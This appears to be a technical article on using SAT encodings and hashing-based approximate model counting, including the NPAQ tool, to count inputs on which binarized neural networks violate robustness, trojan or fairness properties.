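# Hashing-based approximate model counting for binarized neural networks

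## Binarized networks and the question of how many inputs fail

Hashing-based approximate model counting estimates how many solutions a logical formula has. Since 2019, researchers have used it to analyse binarized neural networks (BNNs), whose weights are +1 or −1 and whose neurons each output a single bit. Researchers can encode a BNN and a definition of failure as one formula, in which each solution represents an input on which the network fails. The failure might be a wrong label for an image that differs by two pixels from a correctly classified one, or an income prediction that changes when only the gender entry in a person's record changes. The estimate comes with a margin of error and a probability that it falls within that margin.

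### What a binarized network computes

A layer of a BNN takes a list of bits, written as +1 and −1, and outputs another. Each neuron multiplies each incoming bit by its own weight, sums the results and adds a constant b to get y. Batch normalization, a rescaling step that helps training, turns y into z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ, where μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation from the training phase and α and γ are learned constants. The neuron then outputs +1 if z is zero or more and −1 otherwise. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) also describes a randomized version of this last step, used only in training, so the finished network always gives the same output for the same input. The final layer computes one sum per possible label and picks the label with the largest sum.

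The real-valued constants in a binarized neuron only determine which weighted sums give −1 and which give +1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a neuron with two inputs, weights +1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. For the input (−1, +1), the weighted sum is −2, so y = −2.5 and z = −0.044, and the neuron outputs −1. The other three inputs give z = 0.076 or z = 0.196, so the output is +1. The weighted sum can only be −2, 0 or 2, and the five constants place the cutoff between −2 and 0. The neuron therefore reduces to a rule about bits, outputting −1 exactly when the first bit is −1 and the second is +1.

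Engineers build BNNs mainly for devices with little memory or power. In *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016), Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues reported accuracy close to the best then achieved on three standard image datasets. On one of them, the handwritten digits of MNIST, their network ran seven times faster on a graphics chip than it did with an unoptimized program, a weak baseline, and lost no accuracy.

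Binarized networks save computation by replacing multiplication with counting. Two values of ±1 multiply to +1 when they agree and to −1 when they differ, so if p of a neuron's 256 inputs agree with their weights, the sum is 2p − 256. *DBNN* (2026), a hardware design for classifying the electrical spikes of nerve cells, has a layer of 256 neurons that works this way. Its 65,536 weights fill 8 kilobytes at one bit each, instead of the 256 kilobytes needed for 32-bit numbers. The hidden layers in *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) work the same way on a reprogrammable chip, although the output layer keeps full-precision numbers when the user wants probabilities. Practical BNNs are often only mostly binary, and verification work tends to binarize the remaining parts. Narodytska and colleagues added a step that turns grey-scale pixels into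 bits before they enter the network, which shrank the search and reduced accuracy by less than one percent.

BNNs are attractive for verification because their arithmetic can be exact. Ordinary networks use floating-point numbers, which are rounded during computation, so a property proved for the mathematical network may not hold for the program that runs it. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), who built a solver and a counter specifically for BNNs, point out that this problem disappears when every neuron compares a whole number with a threshold.

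### Formulas, solvers and counts

A Boolean formula combines variables that are true or false (1 or 0) using "and", "or" and "not". Most tools expect it in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a CNF formula joins clauses with "and", so the formula is true when every clause contains at least one true literal. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) gives the example (p or not q) and (q or not p). This formula is true when p and q are both true or both false, which covers two of the four possible assignments. Each of these two assignments is a model, or solution, of the formula, and the number of models is the model count, which is 2 here.

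A SAT (satisfiability) solver finds one solution to a formula or shows that there is none, but it does not count the solutions. Solvers can do this for very large formulas. Narodytska and colleagues turned robustness questions about a network with 500 hidden neurons into formulas that averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and an off-the-shelf solver settled most of them within five minutes each.

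### Whether a bad input exists, and how many there are

Those robustness questions had yes-or-no answers. Narodytska and colleagues took 200 correctly classified images and asked, for each, whether changing every pixel's value by at most ε could make the network mislabel it. On a version of MNIST with patches of photographs behind the digits, the solver settled 191 images for ε = 1 and proved that 138 of them had no such misleading variant. For ε = 5 it settled 104, and only 3 had none. Some of the other 96, on which the solver ran out of time, may well be robust too. The remaining 101 settled images all had a misleading variant, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish an image with one such variant from an image with millions.

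Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, argue for counting the inputs on which a network fails because any trained network will have some errors. Training is a statistical process, and the people who build networks usually claim that a system behaves well with high probability rather than always. A body of earlier work treats adversarial inputs (inputs with small changes that flip the label) as a consequence of this ordinary error. Finding one is therefore no surprise, but an analyst can learn from whether there are many and whether one network has more than another. Yang and colleagues repeat the argument six years later and call purely yes-or-no queries potentially uninformative.

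Checking whether misclassified inputs exist near a point and counting how many there are can rank two networks in opposite orders. *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) illustrates this with two classifiers drawn around the same input. One looks safer because its nearest misclassified point is further away, but misclassified points fill a larger part of the surrounding region.

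The yes-or-no question of whether any bad input exists still matters. An attacker may need only one, and where a single failure is unacceptable, the designer wants a proof that there are none. Counting is useful in the much more common situation where no such proof is possible because bad inputs do exist.

Baluta and colleagues illustrate counting with a network small enough to check by hand. It has three input bits, five hidden neurons and one output bit. It outputs 1 only for the inputs 011, 101 and 111, which are the inputs where x3 is 1 and at least one of x1 and x2 is 1.

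Suppose an attacker wants inputs with x3 = 1 to produce the output 0. This is a small example of a trojan attack, in which someone tampers with a network so that inputs containing a chosen pattern, the trigger, produce a chosen output. One trigger input, 001, already gives 0 in the original network. The attacker then cuts the connection from x2 to one hidden neuron by setting its weight to zero. (A BNN, strictly defined, cannot have a zero weight.) That neuron used to fire when at least two of the three inputs were 1. Its threshold is still two, so it now fires only when x1 and x3 are both 1.

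| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Trigger present (x3 = 1) | Original output | Output after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 001 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 000, 010, 100 and 110 | no | 0 for each | 0 for each |

The input 011 now gives 0, so two of the four trigger inputs give 0, up from one. A SAT solver would report that such an input exists for both networks, even though the count has doubled.

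Baluta and colleagues also consider an attacker who zeroes every incoming weight of three other hidden neurons, nine weights in all. Those neurons then output 1 for every input, but the network's truth table does not change. The amount of tampering with the weights is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the network's behaviour, which is a good reason to count inputs directly.

### Why exact counting is hard

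With three input bits, one can write out the whole table, but the trojan experiments that Baluta and colleagues ran on image classifiers left 96 bits free, which makes 2^96 inputs, or about 8 × 10^28. They also prove that exact counting for BNNs is #P-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions where a computer can check any single proposed solution quickly. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in that class. The proof builds a BNN out of an arbitrary CNF formula. One neuron per clause outputs 1 when at least one literal of the clause is true, and a last neuron outputs 1 when all the clause neurons do. The inputs with output 1 match the solutions of the formula one for one, as long as the copies of a variable that occurs in several clauses agree, a condition that can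 be included in the property. A fast exact counter for BNNs would therefore count the solutions of any CNF formula, which computer scientists widely believe to be much harder than finding a single solution. Zhang and colleagues note that counting stays intractable even for monotone formulas, which contain no negations and can be satisfied by making every variable true. The hardness result concerns the worst case, though, and counting for a particular trained network may be far easier.

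Approximate counting is still hard in the worst case. The same construction rules out any randomized method that always gives a good approximation in polynomial time, unless NP = RP, which would give fast randomized algorithms for satisfiability and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Hashing-based counters pass the hard part to a SAT solver, which also has no good worst-case bound on its running time but is often fast in practice.

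### From SAT encodings to NPAQ

The counting method needed an exact translation of networks into logic, which became available in 2017. According to Narodytska and colleagues, earlier attempts replaced smooth neurons with straight-line approximations and could handle about 20 hidden neurons. Their own encoding of BNNs was exact, so any conclusion about the formula also held for the network. Chih-Hong Cheng, Georg Nührenberg and Harald Ruess independently proposed another SAT encoding of BNNs the same year. Both groups used their formulas to answer yes-or-no questions.

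Baluta and colleagues credit Larry Stockmeyer with the theoretical breakthrough that hash functions, together with a procedure that answers satisfiability questions, can approximate a model count to any chosen accuracy and confidence. At the time, this took far too much computation to run. Better SAT solvers, especially ones that also handle parity constraints, made it practical, and ApproxMC, first published in 2013, became the main family of practical counters. In 2019 Baluta and colleagues combined approximate counting with binarized networks in NPAQ, the Neural Property Approximate Quantifier, and ran it on networks of up to about 50,000 parameters.

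NPAQ goes from a trained network to a number in four steps, which the three-input example can illustrate.

1. Encode the network and the property as one CNF formula. For the trojan question the property is "x3 = 1 and the output is 0".
2. Choose the projection set, the variables over which the counter tells solutions apart. The encoding brings in many helper variables, and one input may go with several settings of them, so the set normally consists of the input bits alone: here x1, x2 and x3.
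3. Count by hashing. The counter adds random parity constraints, each requiring that some random selection of bits contain an even or an odd number of ones, until few enough solutions remain for a SAT solver to list. It then scales the number up to allow for the solutions that the constraints removed.
4. Interpret the count. Dividing it by the number of inputs under consideration gives the violation rate. In the example that is one in four before the tampering and two in four after it, and these figures are probabilities only if all four trigger inputs are equally likely.

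## Turning a trained network and a property into a Boolean formula

According to the tool's documentation, *NPAQ* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the user provides a trained network saved from PyTorch (a common machine-learning library), the input size and a query, such as robustness to two changed bits. An extra option stops the program once it has written the formula. The translation from network to formula has to be right for every input, because a mistake in a single neuron could change the count greatly, and the counting step would not detect it.

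### Folding a neuron into one threshold

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard warn that floating-point and even integer arithmetic is usually inefficient to express in a SAT formula. Encoders therefore do as much of the arithmetic as they can beforehand.

Take a neuron with n inputs. Its weighted sum S is a whole number between −n and n, and the neuron outputs +1 when α(S + b − μ)/σ + γ is zero or more. If α is positive, the encoder can move all the constants to one side:

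S ≥ T, where T = μ − b − σγ/α.

The values −1 and +1 then have to become the truth values 0 and 1. Counting agreements is quicker than substituting x = 2x′ − 1 and collecting terms, as the published derivations do. If p inputs agree with their weights, then S = 2p − n, so the condition is p ≥ (n + T)/2. An input agrees with a weight of +1 when its bit is true and with a weight of −1 when its bit is false, so p is the number of true literals in a list that contains x for every positive weight and ¬x ("not x") for every negative one. Since p is a whole number, the encoder can round the right-hand side up to k = ⌈(n + T)/2⌉.

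In the resulting neuron constraint, the output bit is 1 exactly when at least k of the n input literals are true. Some papers call this a reified or conditional cardinality constraint. The weights determine only which literals are negated, and the other constants determine only k.

Baluta and colleagues work through the first hidden neuron of the three-input network from the trojan example. Its weights are (1, 1, 1), with b = −2, α = 0.8, σ = 1, γ = 2 and μ = −0.37. That gives T = −0.37 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.87 and (3 − 0.87)/2 = 1.065, which rounds up to 2. The neuron fires when at least two of its three inputs are 1. Writing v1 to v5 for the hidden neurons, y for the output and ⇔ for "exactly when", the whole network becomes six constraints:

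- v1 ⇔ x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2
- v2 ⇔ x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 1
- v3 ⇔ ¬x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1
- v4 ⇔ x1 + x2 + ¬x3 ≥ 1
- v5 ⇔ ¬x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 1
- y ⇔ v1 + v2 + v3 + v4 + v5 ≥ 5

The 2019 paper also prints the fifth constraint with different signs, but that version contradicts the truth table next to it. Under the constraints, the attacker who forced v2, v3 and v4 to 1 changed nothing because each of those neurons is 0 on exactly one input, and v1 is already 0 on all three of those inputs.

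When α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality. The neuron then fires when S ≤ T, so at most ⌊(n + T)/2⌋ literals may be true. An encoder can rewrite this as an "at least" constraint by negating every literal. If the neuron above had α = −0.8 and γ = −2, T would still be −0.87, at most one input could be 1, and the constraint would be ¬x1 + ¬x2 + ¬x3 ≥ 2. Narodytska and colleagues (2017) mention only that the rounding changes direction, so a programmer who followed their text literally would encode these neurons incorrectly. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write out the reversed inequality in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*. If α is zero, the input has no effect and the sign of γ determines the output.

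### Where rounding is safe and where it may not be

The rounding is exact, although Baluta and colleagues call it a "sound approximation". Because p is a whole number, p ≥ 1.065 and p ≥ 2 are the same condition. In the worked example, any T greater than −1 and at most 1 would give the same neuron.

The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but a network that still runs its batch normalization in floating point rounds its results. Rounding is unlikely to change the worked neuron's output. Its possible sums are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the one closest to the cutoff gives z = −0.104, which is far larger in magnitude than any rounding error. The formula and the running network can disagree only if a possible sum is so close to the cutoff that a tiny error changes the sign of z. Rounding can also affect the encoder's computation of T, especially if the encoder works at a different precision from the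 network.

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks (Supplementary Material)*, Jia and Rinard add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root in the normalization. An encoder that left this constant out would use a slightly wrong σ, which could give some neurons the wrong k.

Neither risk remains if the deployed device compares p with k directly. Yang and colleagues' definition of a BNN requires the bias to be a whole number, so a trained network with batch normalization fits the definition only after someone has computed the thresholds.

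### Choosing the label

The network predicts the class with the largest score (argmax). To express this choice in Boolean variables, the encoder adds a comparison variable for each pair of classes i and j that is true exactly when the score of i is at least that of j. Class i is the prediction when all its comparison variables are true.

Each comparison between two class scores reduces to another neuron constraint. An incoming bit that has the same weight for classes i and j adds the same amount to both scores, so it drops out. Narodytska and colleagues' 2017 paper gives an example with two classes, two incoming bits, weights (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and biases −0.5 and 0.2. With bits valued −1 or +1, class 1 scores at least as high as class 2 when 2x1 − 2x2 ≥ 0.7. With bits valued 0 or 1, this condition becomes x1 + ¬x2 ≥ 2, which holds only when the first bit is 1 and the second is 0.

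Narodytska and colleagues assume that no two classes tie for the top score. If two do, all the comparisons for both are true and the formula gives the input two labels, whereas a real program picks one. The weighted sums of two classes always differ by an even number, so a tie requires their biases to differ by an even number too. Ties therefore practically never happen with real-valued biases, but they can happen often in a network whose last layer has no biases. Making the comparison strict for one class of each pair would reproduce whatever tie-breaking rule the program uses.

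Batch normalization in the last layer is harder to handle. If every class has its own scaling factor, comparing two scores no longer reduces to counting bits. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* therefore restricts the final normalization, which does not seem to reduce accuracy. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, one network reached 55.22% accuracy with the restricted form and 54.74% with the ordinary one. Removing the final normalization altogether lowered accuracy to 52.04%.

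### From "at least k of n" to clauses

A neuron constraint with k = 1 is almost a clause. The constraint for v2 becomes four clauses. One requires at least one of x1, ¬x2 and x3 to be true if v2 is true, and the other three make v2 true if any of those literals is true. Larger thresholds are harder to encode. Stating "at least 50 of 100" using only the original variables would take a clause for every set of 51 literals, or about 10^29 clauses, so encoders add helper variables for intermediate results.

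Narodytska and colleagues used sequential counters in both papers. A sequential counter goes through the literals in order and keeps a running total, with a helper variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens when at least j of the first i − 1 literals are true, or when at least j − 1 of them are true and literal i is also true. Encoding this rule takes four clauses for each r(i, j), and the last variable, r(n, k), is the neuron's output. For x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 and the input 011, the running total is 0, then 1, then 2, so r(3, 2) is true and the neuron fires.

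NPAQ sorts the bits instead. Its building block is a comparator, which takes two bits and outputs their "or" followed by their "and", so that a 1 always comes before a 0. Three comparators can sort three bits. Starting from 011, comparing the first two positions gives 101, comparing the last two gives 110, and comparing the first two again changes nothing. The second sorted bit is 1, so at least two inputs are 1. In general, the k-th sorted bit is 1 exactly when at least k inputs are. NPAQ's cardinality networks produce only the first k sorted bits, by merging short sorted lists into longer ones, as merge sort does. Some versions of these networks leave out clauses that aren't needed to check satisfiability. Helper variables can then take several values for one input, which is a problem when counting.

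Baluta and colleagues mention two alternatives, adders and binary decision diagrams. Adders compute the number of true literals in binary and compare it with k. Binary decision diagrams are graphs that branch on one variable at a time and record how many true literals have appeared so far. The last two columns of this table give each encoding's growth term for typical neurons, without constant factors.

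| Encoding | Growth per neuron | 100 inputs, k = 50 | 784 inputs, k = 392 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adder | n | 100 | 784 |
| Cardinality network | n log² k | about 3,200 | about 58,000 |
| Sequential counter | n × k | 5,000 | about 307,000 |
| Decision diagram | n² | 10,000 | about 615,000 |

The shorter formula that adders produce isn't necessarily easier to solve, because a solver can often deduce less from a partly filled-in binary sum than from a sorted list. In a later remark, Baluta reports that these encodings perform about equally well in approximate counting, so the choice may matter less than the table suggests. Baluta and colleagues proved that cardinality networks preserve the count, but they only "strongly suspect" that adders and decision diagrams do too.

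### How large the formula gets

A cardinality network for a neuron with n inputs and threshold k needs O(n log² k) clauses and variables, and a layer of m neurons needs m times as many. Baluta and colleagues, who write c for k, treat the threshold as a constant and describe it as the largest value that the network's parameters can take. This gives O(m·n) per layer. The output layer compares s classes in pairs over n incoming bits, which adds O(s²·n). For l layers the total is O(m·n·l + s²·n), which they call linear in the size of the network.

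Since k = ⌈(n + T)/2⌉, a neuron whose cutoff T is near zero has a threshold near n/2, whatever its weights are. The threshold therefore grows with the width of the layer, and O(n log² n) per neuron is a more accurate bound than one that treats k as a constant. Going from 100 inputs to the 784 pixels of a full MNIST image multiplies the number of weights in a layer by about 8 and the size of its cardinality networks by about 18, so "nearly linear" is a fair description of NPAQ's encoding. It doesn't fit the earlier encoding, whose sequential counters would grow by a factor of about 61.

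The output term is small for ten digits but would dominate the formula's size for 1,000 classes, where s² is a million. Some properties avoid most of this growth. To state that an image has lost its correct label, the formula compares only that label with each of the others, which takes s − 1 comparisons. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at many positions in an image, and every position needs its own neuron constraint, so the formula grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of stored weights. Baluta and colleagues tested only fully connected networks.

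In practice the constant factors are large. The largest formulas NPAQ handled had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, for networks with at most about 50,000 parameters. That is roughly 70 variables per parameter, or 35 if the largest formulas contained two copies of a network, as the fairness formulas do. Encoding took at most a minute, so it is not the bottleneck.

Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so their sums may have parts in common. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), by Cheng, Nührenberg, Ruess and Chung-Hao Huang, describes an encoding that computes shared parts once. On a traffic-sign network with three layers of 1,000 neurons, the solver ran out of memory without this factoring but answered a yes-or-no query in under ten minutes with it. In 2020, however, Narodytska and colleagues argued that the neurons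 of an ordinary BNN have rather little to share, because training does nothing to arrange their +1 and −1 weights into common patterns.

They preferred to set weights to zero during training, which removes literals from the neuron constraints. One of their MNIST networks kept 32,000 of its 623,000 weights and lost 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Its robustness formulas averaged 63,000 variables and 224,000 clauses, about two variables per remaining weight. The formulas are probably this small partly because the query allowed only small changes in brightness, which fixed many input bits in advance. With zero weights, one bit can count twice as much as another in an output-layer comparison, so the encoder adds a duplicate of that bit's variable and forces the two to be equal.

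These formulas are hard to solve because of the form of their constraints as well as their size. If a formula required ¬a + ¬b + c ≥ 2 and a were 1, a solver could conclude that b is 0 and c is 1. In a neuron constraint, the output bit records whether the sum reaches 2, and while that bit is unknown, the solver can't conclude anything about b or c. Narodytska and colleagues point out that most constraints in a BNN formula have this form, so solvers have to guess many values before they reach a contradiction. Some newer solvers work on the neuron constraints directly instead of translating them into clauses.

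### Adding the failure

So far the formula describes what the network does on every input. The encoder then adds a description of the failure. Baluta and colleagues give such descriptions for robustness, trojans and fairness. All three can be illustrated with the three-input network, which outputs 1 only for 011, 101 and 111.

| Property | What the encoder adds | Three-input example | Solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
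| Robustness | At most d bits differ from a reference input, and the label changes | Reference 111, d = 1, output 0 | 110 |
| Trojan | The trigger bits have fixed values, and the label is the attacker's target | x3 = 1, output 0 | 001 |
| Fairness | Two copies of the network receive inputs that differ in one attribute, and their outputs differ in a stated direction | x1 is 0 in the first copy and 1 in the second; the outputs are 0 and 1 | x2 = 0, x3 = 1 |

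For robustness, the allowed inputs are those that differ from the reference in at most d positions, a set called a Hamming ball. Baluta and colleagues write this condition as a sum of "exclusive or" terms, one per bit, each equal to 1 when the input and the reference differ at that bit. Because the reference is fixed, each term is a literal, ¬x where the reference bit is 1 and x where it is 0. Requiring at most d of these literals to be true adds one more cardinality constraint. With the reference 111 and d = 1, this constraint is x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2. It allows four inputs, and the network gives the wrong output on one of them. A single clause encodes the changed label by requiring at least one other class to beat the original one.

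Grey-scale images need a different method because a small change in brightness can't be measured by counting flipped bits. Before encoding, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) check whether changing each pixel by at most ε can flip its corresponding bit. They fix the bits that can't flip and leave the others free, so no distance constraint is necessary. Each solution is then a pattern of bits that may represent many grey-scale images.

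The trojan property is the simplest to write. Each trigger pixel becomes a clause with one literal, and so does the target label. The MNIST experiments used 10 by 10 pixel images and left 96 bits free, so the trigger took four such clauses.

Fairness requires two copies of the network with the same weights, because it concerns a pair of predictions. The formula sets the sensitive attribute to a different value in each copy, such as "female" and "male", and makes all other features equal. Each solution then represents two people who differ only in that attribute. In the three-input example, with x1 as the sensitive attribute, there are four such pairs, and changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output for one of them. Real data needs extra clauses. The census records that Baluta and colleagues used have five categories for race, encoded in three bits, so NPAQ has to rule out the three codes that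 don't correspond to any category.

The three versions of the fairness formula count the pairs of people with equal predictions, the pairs where the first person gets the higher prediction, and the pairs where the second does. The equal-predictions version counts good behaviour, so a high count is desirable, unlike in almost all the other formulas. The 2019 paper and Baluta's 2023 thesis number the other two versions in opposite order, so it is easy to mistake the direction of a bias.

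The formula can also encode two different networks instead of the two copies. If both receive the same input and the formula requires their labels to differ, the solutions are the inputs on which the networks disagree. Narodytska and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as a yes-or-no test of whether compressing a network had changed its behaviour. Running a model counter on the same formula gives the number of inputs affected.

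## Counting inputs rather than helper variables

A SAT solver stops at the first solution, so it doesn't matter whether an input appears in one solution or in a thousand, but for a counter this changes the answer. Encoders written for SAT solvers often produce an equisatisfiable formula, which has a solution exactly when the original constraint has one. But a constraint with a billion solutions is equisatisfiable with the one-variable formula "a", which has only one. Baluta and colleagues therefore needed a stricter condition for NPAQ's encodings and a way of counting that ignores the helper variables.

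### One constraint, two solutions

Their example is x1 + x3 ≥ 2, the condition that the first hidden neuron of the three-input network computes after the attacker cuts its connection to x2. Only one setting satisfies it, x1 = x3 = 1. The cardinality network for two inputs is a single comparator, whose outputs y1 and y2 stand for the "or" and the "and" of the inputs. Baluta gives it three clauses:

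- if x1 is 0, then y2 is 0;
- if x3 is 0, then y2 is 0;
- if x1 and x3 are both 0, then y1 is 0.

The encoder then requires y2 to be 1, which forces x1 and x3 to be 1. But no clause forces y1 to be 1 when an input is 1, so y1 can take either value, and the formula has two solutions instead of the constraint's one. The missing clauses don't change a SAT solver's answer, because they have no effect on whether y2 can be 1.

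Without the requirement on y2, the three clauses allow one setting of the helpers for the input 00, two each for 01 and 10, and four for 11, which makes nine solutions for four inputs. Inputs with more ones add more to the count, so dividing the total by a fixed number would not correct it. The numbers of settings multiply across neurons, so an input that leaves 20 helpers free to vary independently appears in about a million solutions.

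### Counting settings of the inputs

Projected model counting avoids this problem by counting only the settings of the projection set that can be extended to a solution by setting the other variables. With the projection set {x1, x3}, the comparator formula has a count of 1.

A counter needs only a small change to do this. Each time the solver returns a solution, the counter adds a blocking clause that rules it out, then calls the solver again. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (Meel, 2017) builds this clause from the projection set alone. Suppose the projection set is x1 and x3, and the solver first returns x1 = 1, x3 = 1, y1 = 0 and y2 = 1. A blocking clause over all four variables would still allow the solution with y1 = 1 and the other values unchanged. The clause "x1 is 0 or x3 is 0" rules out both solutions, and the next call finds none.

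The projected count is correct only if the encoding has the right solutions once the helpers are gone. Baluta and colleagues call a constraint equi-witnessable to its encoding if the encoding keeps all the original variables and meets two conditions:

1. Every solution of the constraint extends to at least one solution of the encoding.
2. Every solution of the encoding becomes a solution of the constraint when the helper variables are dropped.

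Their first lemma states that the projected count of such an encoding equals the model count of the constraint. This holds because the first condition ensures that every original solution appears among the projected ones, and the second ensures that nothing else does. Free helper variables don't change the count, because the first condition requires at least one extension but allows several. Baluta's thesis renames the property "equicardinality", although the older name fits better because the two formulas share the same solutions over the original variables, not just the same number of them.

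Projection removes duplicates, but it can't repair an encoding that allows a neuron to give the wrong output. The comparator example requires x1 + x3 ≥ 2 to be true. Inside the network, this condition may be true or false, and the neuron's bit v1 must be 1 exactly when it is true. If an encoder used the three clauses above and took y2 as v1, v1 could be 0 even when both inputs are 1. The formula would then allow the output 0 for the inputs 101 and 111, on which the real network outputs 1. A fourth clause, "if x1 and x3 are both 1, then y2 is 1", removes this error. Two more clauses make y1 equal to 1 whenever x1 or x3 is 1, so that the inputs also determine the last free helper variable.

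The table applies each version to the trojan question for the tampered network, where the correct answer is 2 (inputs 001 and 011). It assumes the rest of the network has no free helpers.

| Clauses for the comparator | Count over all variables | Count projected onto the inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three clauses above | 8 | 4 |
| With the fourth clause | 4 | 2 |
| With all six clauses | 2 | 2 |

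The three-clause version breaks the second condition, so even its projected count is wrong. Baluta and colleagues' lemma on cardinality networks covers constraints that must hold, so hidden neurons need an extra step. An encoder can split each neuron constraint into two statements: if the output bit is 1, at least k literals are true, and if it is 0, at most k − 1 are. The lemma's reasoning then applies to each half.

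### Joining the encodings

A complete formula joins the encodings of hundreds of neuron constraints and a property. Baluta and colleagues' second lemma gives a condition under which joining preserves the count. In its corrected form, the lemma requires that no helper variable of one encoding appears anywhere in the other. If this holds and each constraint is equi-witnessable to its own encoding, then the conjunction of the two constraints is equi-witnessable to the conjunction of their encodings.

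If a setting of the original variables satisfies both constraints, each encoding has a setting of its own helpers that completes it. The encodings share no helpers, so these settings can't conflict, and together they solve the joined formula. Conversely, dropping the helpers from a solution of the joined formula leaves a setting that satisfies both constraints. An encoder can repeat this step for each neuron. The "original variables" here include the hidden neurons' output bits, which neighbouring layers share. Because the inputs determine all those bits, the number of satisfying settings of the original variables equals the number of satisfying inputs.

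The 2019 paper wrongly requires the variables shared by the two encodings to be exactly the original variables of the two constraints taken together. Neurons in different layers fail this test, although joining their encodings is safe. The test also accepts some unsafe pairs, in which a helper of one encoding is an original variable of the other. Suppose one constraint is "a is true", encoded as "a and h are true" with h as a helper, and the other is "a is true and h is false", encoded as itself. The encodings share exactly a and h, so they pass the test. The two constraints have one solution in common, but the joined encodings have none. Baluta's thesis corrects the condition and credits Jiong Yang, the first author of the 2025 study of BNN solving and counting, with finding the mistake. The correction changes the proof, but the encoding can stay the same as long as every neuron has its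 own helpers.

The inter-neuron factoring of Cheng and colleagues makes neurons share some helper variables, so the lemma doesn't apply to it directly. An analyst can still apply the lemma by treating each shared sum as a separate constraint and its output bits as original variables for the neurons that use them.

A mix-up of variable names would be easiest to miss in a fairness query. The encoder runs the same procedure for both copies of the network and has to use new names for the hidden bits and helpers the second time. If the copies shared their hidden bits, they would always give the same output, so every count of biased pairs would be zero and the network would look perfectly fair. In the three-input example, 001 and 101 get different outputs because v1 is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. A shared v1 can't be both, so the formula would exclude the only biased pair, and projection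 can't restore it.

Free helper variables also distort a fairness count more than a count for a single network, because the numbers of helper settings in the two copies of the network multiply. A pair of people with four settings in one copy and two in the other would appear in eight solutions. The number of settings depends on the inputs, so a count over all variables could even get the direction of a bias wrong. Projecting onto the inputs of one copy counts each pair once, because the fairness property determines the other copy's inputs.

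### Projection set and independent support

An independent support is a set of variables whose values fix all the other variables in every solution, so two different solutions never agree on the whole set. Meel gives the example of a formula that is true when a and b are equal, whose independent supports are {a}, {b} and {a, b}. Adding variables to an independent support always gives another one.

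For the trojan question about the tampered network, with every helper variable fixed, the set {x2} is an independent support because the two solutions, 001 and 011, differ only in x2. Counting over {x1, x3}, which is not an independent support, would merge them into one.

An independent support is easy to confuse with a projection set, partly because the input bits often serve as both. The projection set specifies what is being counted, so changing it can change the correct answer. An independent support is a property of the formula, and replacing it with another affects only how long the counting takes, not the count.

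In the comparator formula with y2 required to be 1, the projection set and the smallest independent support have no variables in common. The projection set is {x1, x3} and gives the correct count, 1. It is not an independent support, because it leaves y1 free. The smallest independent support is {y1}, since the other three variables are 1 in both solutions, and counting over it gives 2. A tool that looked for a small independent support without knowing the projection set would discard both inputs and keep only y1, which has no meaning.

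Baluta and colleagues prove that a BNN's input bits are an independent support of its neuron constraints. If two solutions have the same inputs, they must have the same first-layer bits, then the same second-layer bits, and so on up to the label. But the proof doesn't cover the helper variables that the encoder adds when it turns each neuron constraint into clauses.

The input bits are also an independent support of the finished CNF formula if the clauses defining the helper variables fix their values for each input. Sequential counters with four clauses for each running total fix every helper variable this way, as do comparators with six clauses, so the plain and projected counts agree. If a helper variable can take either value in some solution, only the projected count is right. NPAQ writes a projection set into its CNF file, so its counts are correct in either case. Yang and colleagues'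 counter works directly on neuron constraints and has no such helper variables.

### Shorter parity constraints

Projection also makes counting faster. Each of the counter's random parity constraints, or XOR constraints, includes each eligible variable with probability one half. A constraint over all the variables in NPAQ's largest formulas would contain about 1.75 million variables. The image networks have only 100 input bits and the income networks 66, so a constraint over the inputs contains about 50 and 33 variables, respectively. Meel notes that solvers handle short XOR constraints much more easily.

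Other researchers have shortened these constraints by including each variable with a probability below one half, but this weakens the randomness that the error guarantee relies on. Restricting the constraints to an independent support preserves the guarantee, because each solution still has a distinct setting of the hashed variables. Likewise, each projected solution has a distinct setting of the variables in the projection set.

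For many formulas, nobody knows a small independent support in advance. Alexander Ivrii, Sharad Malik, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi built a tool to find one, called MIS, which Meel's thesis describes. To test a set of variables, MIS makes two copies of the formula, requires them to agree on that set and differ on at least one other variable, and looks for a solution. If there is none, the set is an independent support. MIS then looks for a minimal set, one that would fail the test if any variable were removed. Before this search, it discards variables that a few nearby clauses define, such as x in "x is true exactly when y or b is". It must avoid circular definitions, so it can't discard x because y determines it and then discard y because x does. If time runs out, the set found so far is still valid, only larger than necessary.

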